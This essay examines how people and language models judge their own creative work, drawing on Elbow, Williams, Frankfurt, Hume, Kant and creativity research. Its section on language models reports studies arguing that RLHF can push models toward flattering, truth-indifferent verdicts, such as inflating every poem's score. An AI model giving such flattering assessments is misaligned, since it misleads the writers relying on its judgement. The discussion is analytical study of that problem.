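# Honesty and Judgement in Assessing One's Own Creative Work, in People and in Language Models

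## Expression, judgement and honesty

Self-assessment of creative work is people's judgement of how good their own poems, paintings, songs or stories are. Psychologists measure how closely these judgements match other people's, and teachers of writing have long argued over when, if ever, a writer should make them. People who make creative work are told to stop judging themselves, because judgement makes it hard to work, but they are also told, often by the same teacher, to be honest about whether the work is any good. In recent years the subject has expanded to include language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. These models now write poems on request, and people also ask them how good those poems are.

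A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A poet writes a four-stanza poem about a ferry crossing. Every stanza works except the third, which repeats the image of the second in flatter words and then explains it. A friend reads the poem and asks the poet, "Is it good?" A user asks a language model for a poem on the same subject, gets four stanzas with the same fault in the third, and asks the model the same question.

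The poet has put a thought or feeling into words, which is expression whether or not the poem is any good. She may also have judged the poem, and that judgement is her self-assessment. What she tells her friend about it is her report, which may not match her self-assessment. She may think the third stanza is weak but say the poem is fine, because her friend looks tired and plainly wants a yes. Or she may think it is the best thing she has ever done and call it "just something I was trying out". Writing a weak stanza is a fault but not a lie, because she makes no claim about the poem's quality by writing it. Honesty about quality becomes an issue only when she judges the poem or tells someone how good it is.

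### What the word "judgement" covers

Whether the two pieces of advice conflict depends on what a writer is supposed to stop doing. In *Ranking, Evaluating, Liking*, Peter Elbow (1993) draws on years of teaching writing at American universities to distinguish three acts that people call "judgement". Ranking sums up a performance in one number or grade. Evaluating points out the strengths and weaknesses of its different features. Liking has its ordinary meaning, though Elbow admits he doesn't really understand it. For example, "Six out of ten" ranks the ferry poem. "The image in the second stanza is strong and the third stanza overuses it" evaluates it. The poet can like the poem regardless of its ranking or evaluation.

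Elbow distrusts ranking for two reasons. First, readers don't agree on the score. He cites experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which high-school English teachers gave the same paper different grades, and teachers of geometry and history then differed even more over papers in their own subjects. Organisers of large writing exams do get scorers to agree, but they do it by training them to drop the standards they normally read with. Second, a reader learns nothing about the work from the score except where it falls between "yea" and "boo". Elbow suspects that readers would agree more often on separate remarks about structure or tone than on a total score, a reasonable guess based on the many assessment sessions he has sat in. He is most annoyed by the idea that someone who gives up grades has given up telling good work from bad.

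Elbow thinks it makes perfect sense to say "This is terrible, but I like it", and that writers who can say so improve faster. He says that writers who hate a draft put it in a drawer, while those who like it do the work of fixing it. This differs from the usual story, in which a writer hates the draft, fixes it, and then likes it. He noticed that he was a much pushier critic of essays he wanted for a book than of essays he didn't care for. These are a teacher's recollections, which he calls hypotheses, and the causation could run the other way, since people who write well have more to like. But even if he is wrong about the psychology, a writer can consistently be fond of a poem and have a low opinion of it.

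In *Continuation*, a blog post about grading, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2023) makes a similar division into critique, accreditation and ranking. Accreditation means certifying that work meets a standard. It is not one of Elbow's three categories, although Elbow helped to run a scheme in which several readers decided only whether a student's portfolio was acceptable. The friend's "Is it good?" may well be a request for accreditation. If the poet wants to send the poem to a magazine on Friday, a yes-or-no answer is more useful to her than a score.

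Judgement has one more sense, the most harmful, in which people judge the writer through the work. Elbow defines both ranking and evaluating as judgements of "a performance or person", but going from the performance to the person is a further step. "The third stanza is weak" judges a stanza, while "I am no poet" judges somebody's ability and "I am a fraud" judges their worth. Elbow has seen students take this step. Those with bad grades come to doubt their intelligence and, oddly, many with top grades come to feel like frauds. He also describes teachers who are unforgiving toward their own work and take it out on their students' work. One weak stanza is thin evidence about anyone's ability and no evidence about their worth.

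"Non-judgemental" can therefore rule out different things. A poet can stop condemning herself and still evaluate her work, or give up scores and still say which stanza drags. If she freewrites, filling a page without stopping or showing it to anyone, she puts off evaluation for perhaps ten minutes. Only a permanent ban on every kind of judgement would conflict with the demand for honesty, and it is doubtful that anyone could keep to one. *On Evaluation and Its Enemies*, an essay on judgement in intellectual and artistic life, argues that attempts to abolish judgement merely hide it and often make it more arbitrary. A poet who refuses to judge still decides when to stop writing and which poem to show a friend. However, the essay counts both evaluating and ranking as judgement, and its argument is much stronger for evaluating, since a poet can decide to cut a stanza without scoring the poem.

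### Sincerity and accuracy

If the poet does evaluate the work, doing so truthfully takes two virtues that the philosopher Bernard Williams describes in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Accuracy means doing one's best to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity means that what one says reveals what one believes. Pocius (2020) points out in *Truthfulness*, a dissertation on Williams, that truthfulness in this sense requires more than honesty as people commonly use the word, because one must take some care in forming beliefs as well as say what they are.

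Accuracy depends partly on method, such as rereading the poem aloud or leaving it for a week. It also depends on the will, and Williams calls it a virtue because some of the obstacles to finding the truth are internal, such as laziness, wishful thinking and self-deception. He says that wanting the truth on some question means wanting to believe that P if P, and wanting to believe that not P if not P. For the ferry poem, that means wanting to conclude that the third stanza is weak if it is weak and sound if it is sound. A poet who has decided in advance that everything she writes is bad fails this test, as does one who has decided that it is all good.

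Williams describes two ways in which wishes interfere with inquiry. People may want a belief to be true because of its content, as a poet wants her poem to be good, or because the belief is theirs, as when she has told her workshop that the ferry poem is her best and would like to have been right. People judging their own work face both at once. Williams adds that the difficulty of inquiry makes the influence of these wishes harder to notice. Nobody knows beforehand which further check would reveal something, so it is easy to feel that one has checked enough. A poet who reads her draft once, at midnight, just after finishing it, has stopped checking at a convenient moment, though she has not lied to herself. Williams attributes self-deception at least as much to the carelessness of the self who is deceived as to the dishonesty of the self who deceives.

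A belief may innocently follow a wish when the person changes the facts. The poet can rewrite the third stanza, and then her belief that it works may become true. She fails at accuracy if she raises her verdict without changing the stanza. Ambition does not have to corrupt the verdict either. Williams remarks that poets of the ancient world and the Renaissance who sought fame through notable verse knew they would not get it without the notable verse. He also concedes that science may be stricter than verse about what counts as an achievement. This matters because a poet who misjudges a stanza may wait a long time for anything to correct her.

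Care and candour can each be present without the other, which gives four possible answers to the friend's question.

| | She says what she believes | She says something else |
|---|---|---|
| **She took care over the verdict** | She rereads the poem, sees that the third stanza is weak, and says so. | She sees that the third stanza is weak and tells her friend that the whole poem works. |
| **She took no care** | Still pleased at having finished, she believes that the whole poem works and says so. | She believes that the whole poem works but says, out of modesty, that the third stanza drags. |

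The last case is odd because the friend hears a true sentence from a writer who neither checked it nor meant it. Conversely, a careful and candid poet can still be mistaken, since care only makes mistakes less likely, and an honest mistake of that kind is not a failure of truthfulness. In everyday life, the mixed cases cause most of the trouble. Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, observes that there is little good in being sincere about childish fantasies, or in working hard to understand reality and then keeping the result to oneself. The poet could do the second without lying, by seeing the fault and changing the subject. Levine allows that some things are rightly private, and that a person can spend far too much effort on the truth of a small matter. A poet does not need to set a birthday verse aside for a week before judging it, for example.

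### Speech without regard to truth

All four of those poets have a belief about the poem, even the two who misreport it. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt (1988) described a speaker whose beliefs hardly affect what he says. In his central example, Fania Pascal is in hospital after having her tonsils out, and she tells Ludwig Wittgenstein, who is visiting, that she feels like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein answers in disgust that she has no idea how a run-over dog feels. Frankfurt finds this reaction absurdly intolerant but thinks it identifies a real fault. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad, but Wittgenstein took her to be making no attempt at accuracy, rather than trying and making a careless slip.

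Pascal's remark was a simile. In a poem it would have been expression, and a reader would have asked whether it was vivid or stale. Wittgenstein took it as a report on her condition, where the difference between true and false is crucial, and his objection makes sense only on that reading. Frankfurt also makes room for talk that is not meant as a report. In what Americans call a bull session, people try out thoughts and attitudes to hear how they sound, and everyone present understands that nobody is committed to them. This differs from bullshit because nobody is pretending. A first draft is much like a bull session. Pocius similarly argues that a truthful life also needs times when concern for the truth is suspended, and cites the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott on play and creative experience. A poet who writes for an hour without asking whether the lines are any good deceives no one, unless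 she then tells a friend that she carefully judged every line.

The bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, conceals his indifference to whether what he says is true. A liar has to think she knows the truth in order to steer people away from it. The bullshitter may say something true, and may not even want to deceive anyone about the facts, but he pretends to be describing how things are while choosing his words for some other effect. Writers do this both when they praise their own work and when they disparage it. A poet can write "It's my strongest collection yet" for a book jacket, or say "Oh, it's rubbish, really" at a party, without considering whether either is true of the poems. Frankfurt thinks bullshitting is worse for the truth than lying, because people who make a habit of it may lose the ability to attend to how things are. He also says that bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances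 oblige people to talk about what they do not know. A poet whose friend wants a verdict thirty seconds after she writes the last line is in a similar position, though she can answer "I can't tell yet."

An artist owes honesty to more than her own feelings. Frankfurt closes his essay by attacking the ideal of being true to oneself, which he sees as a retreat by people who have lost confidence in getting the world right. He also finds nothing in experience to suggest that facts about oneself are the easiest to know. The poet who wrote the ferry poem may be entirely true to how the crossing felt and still have written a flat third stanza.

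### Bias and discrimination

Accuracy, as Williams describes it, is a quality of people. Measuring how well people judge requires comparing their verdicts with a standard, and the comparison yields two numbers that are easy to confuse. Suppose that two writers have each written five poems. A panel of readers scores the poems out of ten and gives both sets the same scores. Each writer also scores her own poems.

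| Poem | Readers | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Bias is the average amount by which the self-scores lie above or below the standard. Writer A scores every poem two points too high, so her bias is +2. Writer B's differences are +4, 0, 0, −2 and −2, which add up to 0, so she has no bias. Discrimination is how well the self-scores separate the better poems from the worse ones, whatever their average level. A common measure is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. The correlation with the readers' scores is 1 for Writer A and 0 for Writer B. The readers gave an average of 5 to the two poems Writer B scored 6, to the two she scored 4 and to the one she scored 5, so her scores don't help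 predict theirs.

A is the more useful guide, provided that she or her friend knows about her bias. B's scores are closer to the readers' on average, missing by 1.6 points where A's miss by 2, and B is also right about the general level of her work, which A is not. But writers mostly need verdicts to make choices, such as which poem to send out or which stanza to cut. Suppose a magazine takes any poem the readers would score 6 or higher. Going by her own scores, B sends the best of her five poems and the worst. A sends four, two of which fall short. Once somebody tells A that her scores run two points high, she can subtract two from each and send exactly the two poems that qualify, whereas B can't make any such correction.

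Harsher scoring doesn't change this. A third writer who scored the same poems 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would sound much more honest than A, but she would be just as far off and just as good at telling her poems apart. Harsh self-criticism can be accurate or useless, and readers can't tell which from its tone. Given what Elbow reports about readers, another panel might also have scored the poems differently, which would change both the bias and the correlation.

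### How a language model writes and judges

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, which makes it good at continuing bad poems as well as good ones. They then train it further to raise a score called a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. For mathematics or computer code, they can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check. No such check exists for a poem about a ferry, so the reward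 is based on somebody's preference or a prediction of it.

When the user asks whether the poem is good, the model generates text just as it did when it wrote the poem. The poem and the question are now part of the text so far, and the model continues it with a verdict, sometimes after writing out some reasoning. It may have no record of what the third stanza was meant to do, and in a new conversation it has only the poem, as it would with a stranger's. The term "self-assessment" therefore fits a model loosely, because the verdict is new text about earlier text, and the same training shaped how the model writes both. Developers use this ability in judge models, which are language models that score or compare texts, possibly including their own. These scores can also serve as the reward for training.

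*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's account to this arrangement. It argues that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so the training builds in indifference to truth whatever anyone intends. Stated that flatly, the claim goes too far, because people who compare answers do mark down the errors they notice, and the reward favours truth to that extent. The argument is stronger where people can't see the error, or where they would rather have a pleasant answer than the true one, as a user who asks whether a poem is good may. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how far RLHF moved the output of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b towards indifference to truth, and reports a systematic shift. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as a marketplace and politics, not verdicts on poems.

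If the same pressure acts on those verdicts, it could affect them in two ways. A reward for pleasing answers might raise every score by two points, which would make the model like Writer A, and a user could learn to subtract them. Or it might train the model to give every poem an eight, which on the five poems above is a bias of +3 with no discrimination. A user who has asked about only one poem cannot tell these two cases apart.

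## What makes a verdict on a creative work true

Writers A and B counted as accurate or inaccurate only because the scores from a panel of readers served as the right answers. If the panel's opinions are no better than the writer's, a gap between their scores shows only that their tastes differ. A self-assessment can be accurate only if something makes it true, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what that is. Psychologists need a standard before they can measure accuracy, so many have based one on expert opinion without waiting for philosophers to agree.

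### If "good" only voices a liking

The simplest answer, which philosophers call subjectivism about artistic value, is that there is nothing to get right. David Hume sets out this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before arguing against most of it. On this view, a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing outside itself, so a thousand readers can have a thousand different feelings about one poem without any of them being mistaken. If it is right, a poet who calls her poem good is only saying that she likes it, or expressing that liking as a cheer would, and honesty requires only sincerity. She can pretend to like the poem, or misread her own feelings, for instance by taking relief at having finished for pleasure in the poem. But she can't like the poem, know that she likes it, and still be wrong that it is good.

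Suppose the poet finishes the ferry poem at midnight, loves it and tells her friend it is good. At breakfast she rereads it unchanged, finds it flat and says it isn't good. She will probably think she was wrong at midnight, and she may well tell her friend to ignore what she said. But subjectivism implies that both verdicts were true when she gave them, and that they conflict no more than being hungry at seven conflicts with being full at eight. Subjectivism also makes Elbow's "This is terrible, but I like it" a contradiction, although people often say such things and others understand them.

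A subjectivist can repair the view by saying that "good" means what the poet would like after a night's sleep and several readings. Her verdict at midnight then becomes a prediction about her own later liking, which turns out to be false at breakfast. This is better, but the subjectivist needs a reason to trust the later verdict over the earlier one. Hume offers some reasons. A first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts relate, and florid writing often pleases at first but soon palls. He adds that a man with a fever would not insist that his palate could judge flavours. These reasons concern the state of the reader, so they don't always favour the later verdict. A poet who rereads her draft with a headache, just after a rejection letter, is no better placed to judge it than she was at midnight. But anyone who accepts reasons of this kind already thinks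 that some likings are better evidence than others.

Whether most people do think so is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) argues that people who call all taste relative still debate music as if some opinions were better, and that only someone who believes verdicts can be right or wrong can admit to having made a wrong one. It then considers a survey by Cova and Pain (2012), who used direct questions to challenge the idea that people take verdicts on beauty to be correct or incorrect. The entry replies that people often describe their own practice badly, just as participants in a ritual may be unable to explain it. That is fair, but the same reply would rule out almost any survey, so the argument has to rest on what people do, such as the poet taking back her midnight verdict, which is better evidence than survey answers.

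### The joint verdict of good judges

Hume starts from extreme cases. He says that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would look as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London. Hume infers that certain qualities please people by nature, and that something has usually impaired the judgement of those who miss them. But he also thought it absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and few readers would agree now.

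Hume argues that a good judge needs five things. The first is delicacy, the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture. The second is practice in the art, which includes reading the particular work more than once. The judge also needs to have compared works of different merit, to be free of prejudice, and to have enough good sense to see how a work's parts fit together and serve its purpose. Few people have all five, he says, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

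Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other that it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Windsor (2023) observes in *Not Circular* that everyone agreed the wine was good, and the key confirmed only the particular taints. Finding the same image in the second and third stanzas of the ferry poem is like finding the key. It doesn't show that the repetition spoils the poem, since ballads repeat lines on purpose. Hume would settle that question with general rules drawn from works that have lasted. The critic shows the doubter a principle at work in examples the doubter already accepts, then shows that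 it applies here too. If the poet winces when other poets explain their images, her friend can point out that she has just done it herself. Such rules give evidence but not proof, since, in Windsor's example, an oversized hand may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

The best-known objection to this account is that it is circular. Windsor takes the objection from the philosopher Peter Kivy. In Kivy's version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Good sense and freedom from prejudice avoid this problem because people can recognise them outside art. Delicacy is harder to defend, since it means noticing the qualities that make a work good or bad. Windsor answers that people can identify some good works by the test of time, without a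 special class of critic. They can draw rules from those works and use the rules to identify people with delicacy, who can then judge new work.

That removes the circularity, but it leaves a poet with practical problems. The test of time is slow, and its results can change. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century and came back only in the early twentieth. The ferry poem is a day old, and rules drawn from much older poems may fit it badly.

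### Where a maker falls short

A poet judging her own poem can meet most of Hume's requirements for a critic. Writing gives her practice and reading gives her comparisons, though a beginner may have read little besides her own drafts. She has read the poem far more often than any critic, and nobody knows its purpose better. But she fails Hume's requirement to be free from prejudice. He asks a critic who is the author's friend, enemy or rival to forget it and read as "a man in general". The poet is the author, and her closeness to the work can bias her in its favour or sometimes make her too harsh. Hume also asks the critic to take the position of the intended audience. If the third stanza describes a ferry crossing, the poet remembers the cold and the smell of diesel, even if the words don't convey them to anyone else. Rereading helps a critic, but it may make this problem worse for the poet,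 because after a while she hardly needs the words to recall the scene. Leaving the poem for a week probably helps with both problems. Even if she judges well, though, hers is only one judgement, and Hume's standard is the joint verdict of good critics.

Good judges will also differ without any of them being at fault. Hume allows for differences of temperament, age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some readers will forgive twenty faults for one fine stroke. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes these blameless differences, and that the judges need not converge. On that reading, the truth about the ferry poem might be a spread of responses. It could be right to say "Readers who like plain poems will like this more than the others do",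 and a score of seven out of ten would be too precise.

### A demand for agreement that nobody can prove

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), agrees that a verdict of taste rests on felt pleasure, but he thinks that calling something beautiful claims more than calling it pleasant. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him. Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to call a poem "beautiful for me", because whoever calls it beautiful demands the same delight from everyone. This demand isn't a prediction, since the speaker may know that others won't share his delight.

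The speaker can't prove the verdict either. Kant writes that if a poem doesn't please someone, a hundred people praising it won't change his inmost conviction, and neither will a critic who shows that it obeys all the rules. Similarly, Kant says, someone who hears that a dish contains only ingredients he likes still has to taste it to judge it. People can still argue about taste in the hope of coming to agree.

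Suppose a poet thinks her poem is good, but all its readers dislike it. By Hume's standard she is wrong if those readers have his five qualities and the disagreement isn't a blameless one. Kant says that the unfavourable judgement of others may rightly make her suspicious of her own judgement but can never convince her that hers is wrong. She may wonder whether she has read enough poems of that kind, and she should look again. If she still finds it beautiful, she can honestly say, "Everyone who has read it dislikes it, and I still think it's good." She can't honestly adopt the readers' verdict just because it is theirs. Kant describes a young poet who goes along with the public because he wants recognition, while privately thinking that it has bad taste, and this poet is insincere whoever is right about the poem.

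The same passage justifies the stubborn bad poet as well as the original one, and at the time neither can tell which he is. Kant's young poet gives up his early opinions only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. Kant also thinks people often mistake a more personal pleasure for the pleasure of taste, which must be free of any stake in the thing judged. A poet who hopes to see her poem in print has such a stake, so her certainty is less reliable than a stranger's.

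Scholars disagree about what Kant means when he says that a judgement of taste demands everyone's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean that some verdicts are correct and others incorrect, so people ought to share the correct ones. Harbin, in *Universality Without Normativity*, argues that Kant did not mean that people ought to agree, and that his theory is plausible only without that claim. If Harbin is right, a poet can maintain that her poem is good without accusing readers who disagree of any failure.

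### Success at what the maker was trying to do

A poet's verdict could also be accurate about whether her poem does what she meant it to do. Hume says that every work has a purpose and is better or worse depending on how well it serves that purpose. But the purposes he lists belong to kinds of work: eloquence should persuade, history should instruct, and poetry should please by means of the passions and the imagination. A poet has smaller aims of her own, such as writing sixteen lines that name the harbour and finishing them by her father's birthday. She can do all of that and still write a bad poem. If she meant a poem to be funny but readers find it sad and are glad to have read it, she has missed her aim and written a good poem.

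Some creative work has an aim that anyone can check. *Creative metacognition in design thinking* (von Thienen, Weinstein and Meinel, 2023) describes Stanford students who set out to make a reading lamp for under $20, for countries without reliable electricity, when large lighting companies had said it would cost at least $120. The lamp's price shows whether the students met that target, but not whether the lamp is pleasant to read by. The paper points out that most creative tasks have better and worse solutions but no single correct one, which makes it hard to measure how accurately people judge what they make.

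A poet can easily change her account of a poem's aim after writing it. If she notices that her third stanza is flat, she may decide that she meant it to be flat, like the water it describes. She is the best authority on what she intended, so nobody else can show that her account has changed. If she writes the aim down before judging the poem, she can at least check her later account against it.

### A working standard from expert ratings

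In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to measure creativity without first defining it. Her consensual assessment technique counts a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. As Cseh and Jeffries (2019) describe the procedure in *A Scattered CAT*, researchers collect works that people made for the same or a similar task, then recruit judges who know the field and show them the works in different random orders. Unlike the scorers in Elbow's large writing exams, the judges use their own standards. They rate the works against one another, without training or discussion. The researchers then calculate how far the judges agree and, if they agree enough, use the ratings to rank the works.

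The usual measure of agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely the average of this panel would match the average of another panel like it. Researchers generally want at least .70. If any two judges correlate at r on average, then for n judges alpha is roughly

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

It therefore rises with the number of judges, even when each pair agrees no better than before.

For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had 205 college students write short science-fiction poems modelled on haiku, in about ten minutes each. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

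| | Ten poets | 106 students |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the whole group | .83 | .94 |
| Alpha adjusted to ten raters | .80 | .58 |
| Correlation between any two raters, worked back from the whole group's alpha | about .33 | about .12 |

The students seem more reliable than the poets only because there were more of them. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only .22, so how the students rated a poem was a poor guide to how the poets rated it.

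The gap between novices and experts isn't always so wide. Cseh and Jeffries cite research in which novices' ratings of films correlated very highly with critics', and other research in which novices agreed with experts more about short stories than about poems. In Amabile's work on children's collages, inter-rater reliability was .88 among art teachers and .73 among psychologists.

Low agreement among judges limits how accurate anyone can appear to be. If a writer perceived perfectly what the ten poets' ratings have in common and scored her own poems by it, her scores would correlate with the panel's average at about .91, the square root of alpha. They would correlate with a single poet's ratings at only about .58, because so much of one person's ratings is peculiar to that person. A researcher who used a single reader as the standard and found a correlation of .40 might call a writer a poor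 judge of her own work, even though the correlation would be about .70 after correcting for that reader's quirks. If the judges don't agree at all, their ratings can't be used to measure her accuracy.

High agreement can also mislead, because alpha, like the correlation for Writer A, does not measure the general level of the scores. The poets in Kaufman and colleagues' study gave an average of 3.1 and the students 4.5, so a writer who gave her own poem a 4 would have overrated it by the poets' standard and underrated it by the students'. The students' figures need some caution, since the highest average reported for a poem is 6.88 on a scale that stops at 6. The ratings are also relative to the set, so a 6 means that a poem was among the most creative of 205 ten-minute poems. Expert panels are therefore a better standard for discrimination than for bias.

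The procedure comes fairly close to Hume's joint verdict, since the poets had practice, read every poem twice, compared each with many others and knew the authors only by number. But they rated creativity rather than quality, and their agreement doesn't prove them right. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that experts may share an unsuitable standard, and that a film studio wanting to predict ticket sales might do better to ask ordinary filmgoers.

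### What an honest verdict can say

The poet can give her friend several answers, which differ mainly in what could show them to be wrong.

| Kind of verdict | What she might say | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A liking | "I like it this morning." | Signs that she doesn't, such as never wanting to reread it |
| A prediction about readers | "Most of my workshop will lose interest in the third stanza." | The workshop's answers when she asks them |
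| A comparison | "It's better than the last three poems I wrote." | Practised readers who don't know the order of writing and prefer the others |
| A list of faults | "The third stanza repeats an image and then explains it." | The stanza itself |

A subjectivist can accept a poet's statement that she likes her poem and her prediction that readers will too, since both concern what people feel. If she also claims that it is better than certain other poems, but good judges prefer the others, then for Hume her claim is false, while for Kant she only has a reason to look again. Someone who distrusts every standard of taste can still check whether an image appears twice in the poem, but not whether the repetition is a fault. A list of faults is also incomplete as a verdict, because faults can't simply be added up into an overall judgement. Windsor remarks that spotting the oversized hand in Caravaggio's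 *The Supper at Emmaus* does little to establish how good the painting is. Similarly, a poet who has correctly found every weak line in her poem may still not know whether to send it out.

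## The case for suspending judgement while making

A poet who wants to give her friend an honest verdict on the ferry poem has to judge it at some point, but she doesn't have to do so while writing it. For more than two centuries, writers and teachers have advised people to keep writing and judging apart. Most of them also said when to start judging again, though that part of the advice is easy to forget.

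### From Schiller's letter to freewriting

On 1 December 1788 the poet Friedrich Schiller wrote to his friend Christian Gottfried Körner, who had complained that he could not create anything. Schiller blamed the constraint that Körner's intelligence put on his imagination. In a creative mind, he wrote, the intelligence has "withdrawn its watchers from the gates", so that ideas rush in pell-mell, and it examines them only once they have gathered. He thought critics produce so little because they are ashamed or afraid of the passing madness that all creators go through: "you reject too soon and discriminate too severely." Schiller's reason for waiting was that an idea that looks trivial by itself may become important because of the one that follows it, so the first must be kept long enough to consider the two together.

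Otto Rank pointed the letter out to Sigmund Freud, who quoted it in his book on dreams to explain what he asked of his patients. A patient rested with his eyes closed and reported everything that came to mind, even if it seemed unimportant or nonsensical. Freud noted that criticism leads people to reject some thoughts after noticing them and to suppress others before noticing them. He wanted both kinds as material to interpret piece by piece afterwards, so he too was postponing the critical work. But he wasn't trying to help his patients write good poems, and their success at talking freely is no evidence that poets write better that way.

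In the 1940s the American advertising executive Alex Osborn turned the advice into a rule for meetings. In what he called brainstorming, people produce as many ideas as they can, the wilder the better, and combine or improve on one another's, but nobody may criticise. This ban, which became known as deferred judgement, was temporary from the start. Innovation Origins' *The value of a good brainstorm* reprints Osborn's 1948 wording, which withholds criticism "until the next day". Osborn also wanted a problem narrow enough for everyone to work on the same question, and he treated the session as only one stage in solving it.

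Peter Elbow's freewriting applies the same principle to a person writing alone. In *Freewriting*, Elbow (1973) tells people to write for ten minutes, at least three times a week, without stopping, looking back or crossing anything out. A writer who can't think of a word draws a squiggle, and one who has nothing to say writes "I can't think what to say" until something comes to mind. Elbow invites students to show him the result but lets them keep it to themselves if they prefer, because he thinks the exercise helps by providing no feedback.

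Elbow thinks most writing needs editing. "The problem is that editing goes on at the same time as producing," he writes. A writer can work for two hours to get a paragraph right, discover that it isn't right at all, and give up. Elbow also believes that constant interruption suppresses a writer's natural voice, which he regards as the main source of power in her writing, though he admits he doesn't know how it works.

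Elsewhere in *Freewriting*, Elbow calls the exercise "push-ups in withholding judgment", meant to help people judge better afterwards. In *Process Pedagogy*, a history of the teaching movement that Elbow helped to start, Tobin (2001) quotes two similar aims from Elbow's first book: to help people generate words without judging them, and to improve their judgement of what to keep and what to throw away. Tobin was so taken with these ideas that he let his students choose their subjects and stopped grading their first drafts. He recalls that the class had more energy but the drafts weren't very good.

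### The argument and its premises

Schiller, Osborn and Elbow never set their argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Early ideas often look worse than they are.
2. Judging ideas as they arrive takes up attention and makes people afraid, so they have fewer of them.
3. An idea that somebody has rejected can't lead to a better one.
4. So people should produce first and judge later.

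The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that people can pick out the good ideas once they have many. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood would have objected much earlier in the argument, because he thought that artists judge while they make. But a good deal of it can be tested by experiment.

Schiller's claim about unpromising ideas has some support. In *When Silver Is Gold* (2019), Justin Berg asked people to rank their initial ideas by promise, then looked at how the ideas turned out after development. The idea people ranked second tended to do better than the one they ranked first. They had undervalued it only slightly, so anyone who kept her top two or three ideas would have kept it. Other experiments point to a different reason for carrying on. When people list unusual uses for a brick, their later answers tend to be more original than their first ones. Someone who finds her first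 ideas dull is therefore often right, but she should keep going because better ideas may follow.

### Attention and fear

Elbow's evidence about attention comes from teaching and from watching himself. He says he is always thinking about the "general mushiness" of his prose as he tries to write. Ronald Kellogg tested the idea in 1988 by having college students write letters. He asked some to write a rough first draft without worrying about phrasing, and others to polish their sentences from the start. The students who wrote rough drafts did put off their revising, but their finished letters were no better. Outlining first did improve the letters, and outlining involves a fair amount of judging. But these students were writing short pieces on set subjects and weren't stuck, whereas for a blocked writer any draft is a gain.

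Fear of judgement is easier to study, because an experimenter can tell people that somebody will judge their work. Teresa Amabile asked women at a university to make collages and told some of them that artists would evaluate the results. Those women generally made less creative collages, except when Amabile had also told them explicitly what would count as creative. This exception suggests that expecting judgement harms people's creativity less when they know the criteria.

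Experiments on groups have given conflicting results. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis on brainstorming, put 171 psychology students into groups of three and varied how much the students expected outsiders to evaluate their ideas. Expecting more evaluation did not significantly reduce the number of ideas. In 2004, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues told groups in the United States and France to debate and even criticise one another's ideas. These groups tended to produce more ideas than groups that followed Osborn's rules.

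All these experiments concern judgement by other people. Osborn's rules are also meant to free people from the inhibiting effects of self-criticism, as Diehl and Stroebe (1987) explain in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. Self-criticism is harder for an experimenter to control, so the claim that suspending it helps has the least evidence, though it matters most to a poet working alone.

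Osborn's four rules do better when researchers test them together. Feinberg and Nemeth write in *The “rules” of brainstorming* that most research has found that groups given the rules outperform groups given no specific rules, though they also ask whether the rules might impede creativity. But the result is hard to interpret, because experimenters who tell people not to criticise also ask them for as many ideas as possible, and that request alone may increase the number of ideas.

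### What a rejected idea might have led to

*Brainstorming Updated*, an article in a trade journal, explains that Osborn was so tolerant of poor ideas because he thought an idea's own worth mattered less than the other ideas it might trigger, whether in the person who had it or in somebody else. That is plausible, but a rejected idea can still lead to others. A poet who crosses out "grey water" can still see the words, and they may lead her to "the colour of dishwater". Freud distinguished suppressing a thought before noticing it from rejecting it afterwards. The poet loses whatever a suppressed thought might have led to, but she may lose nothing by rejecting one she has noticed.

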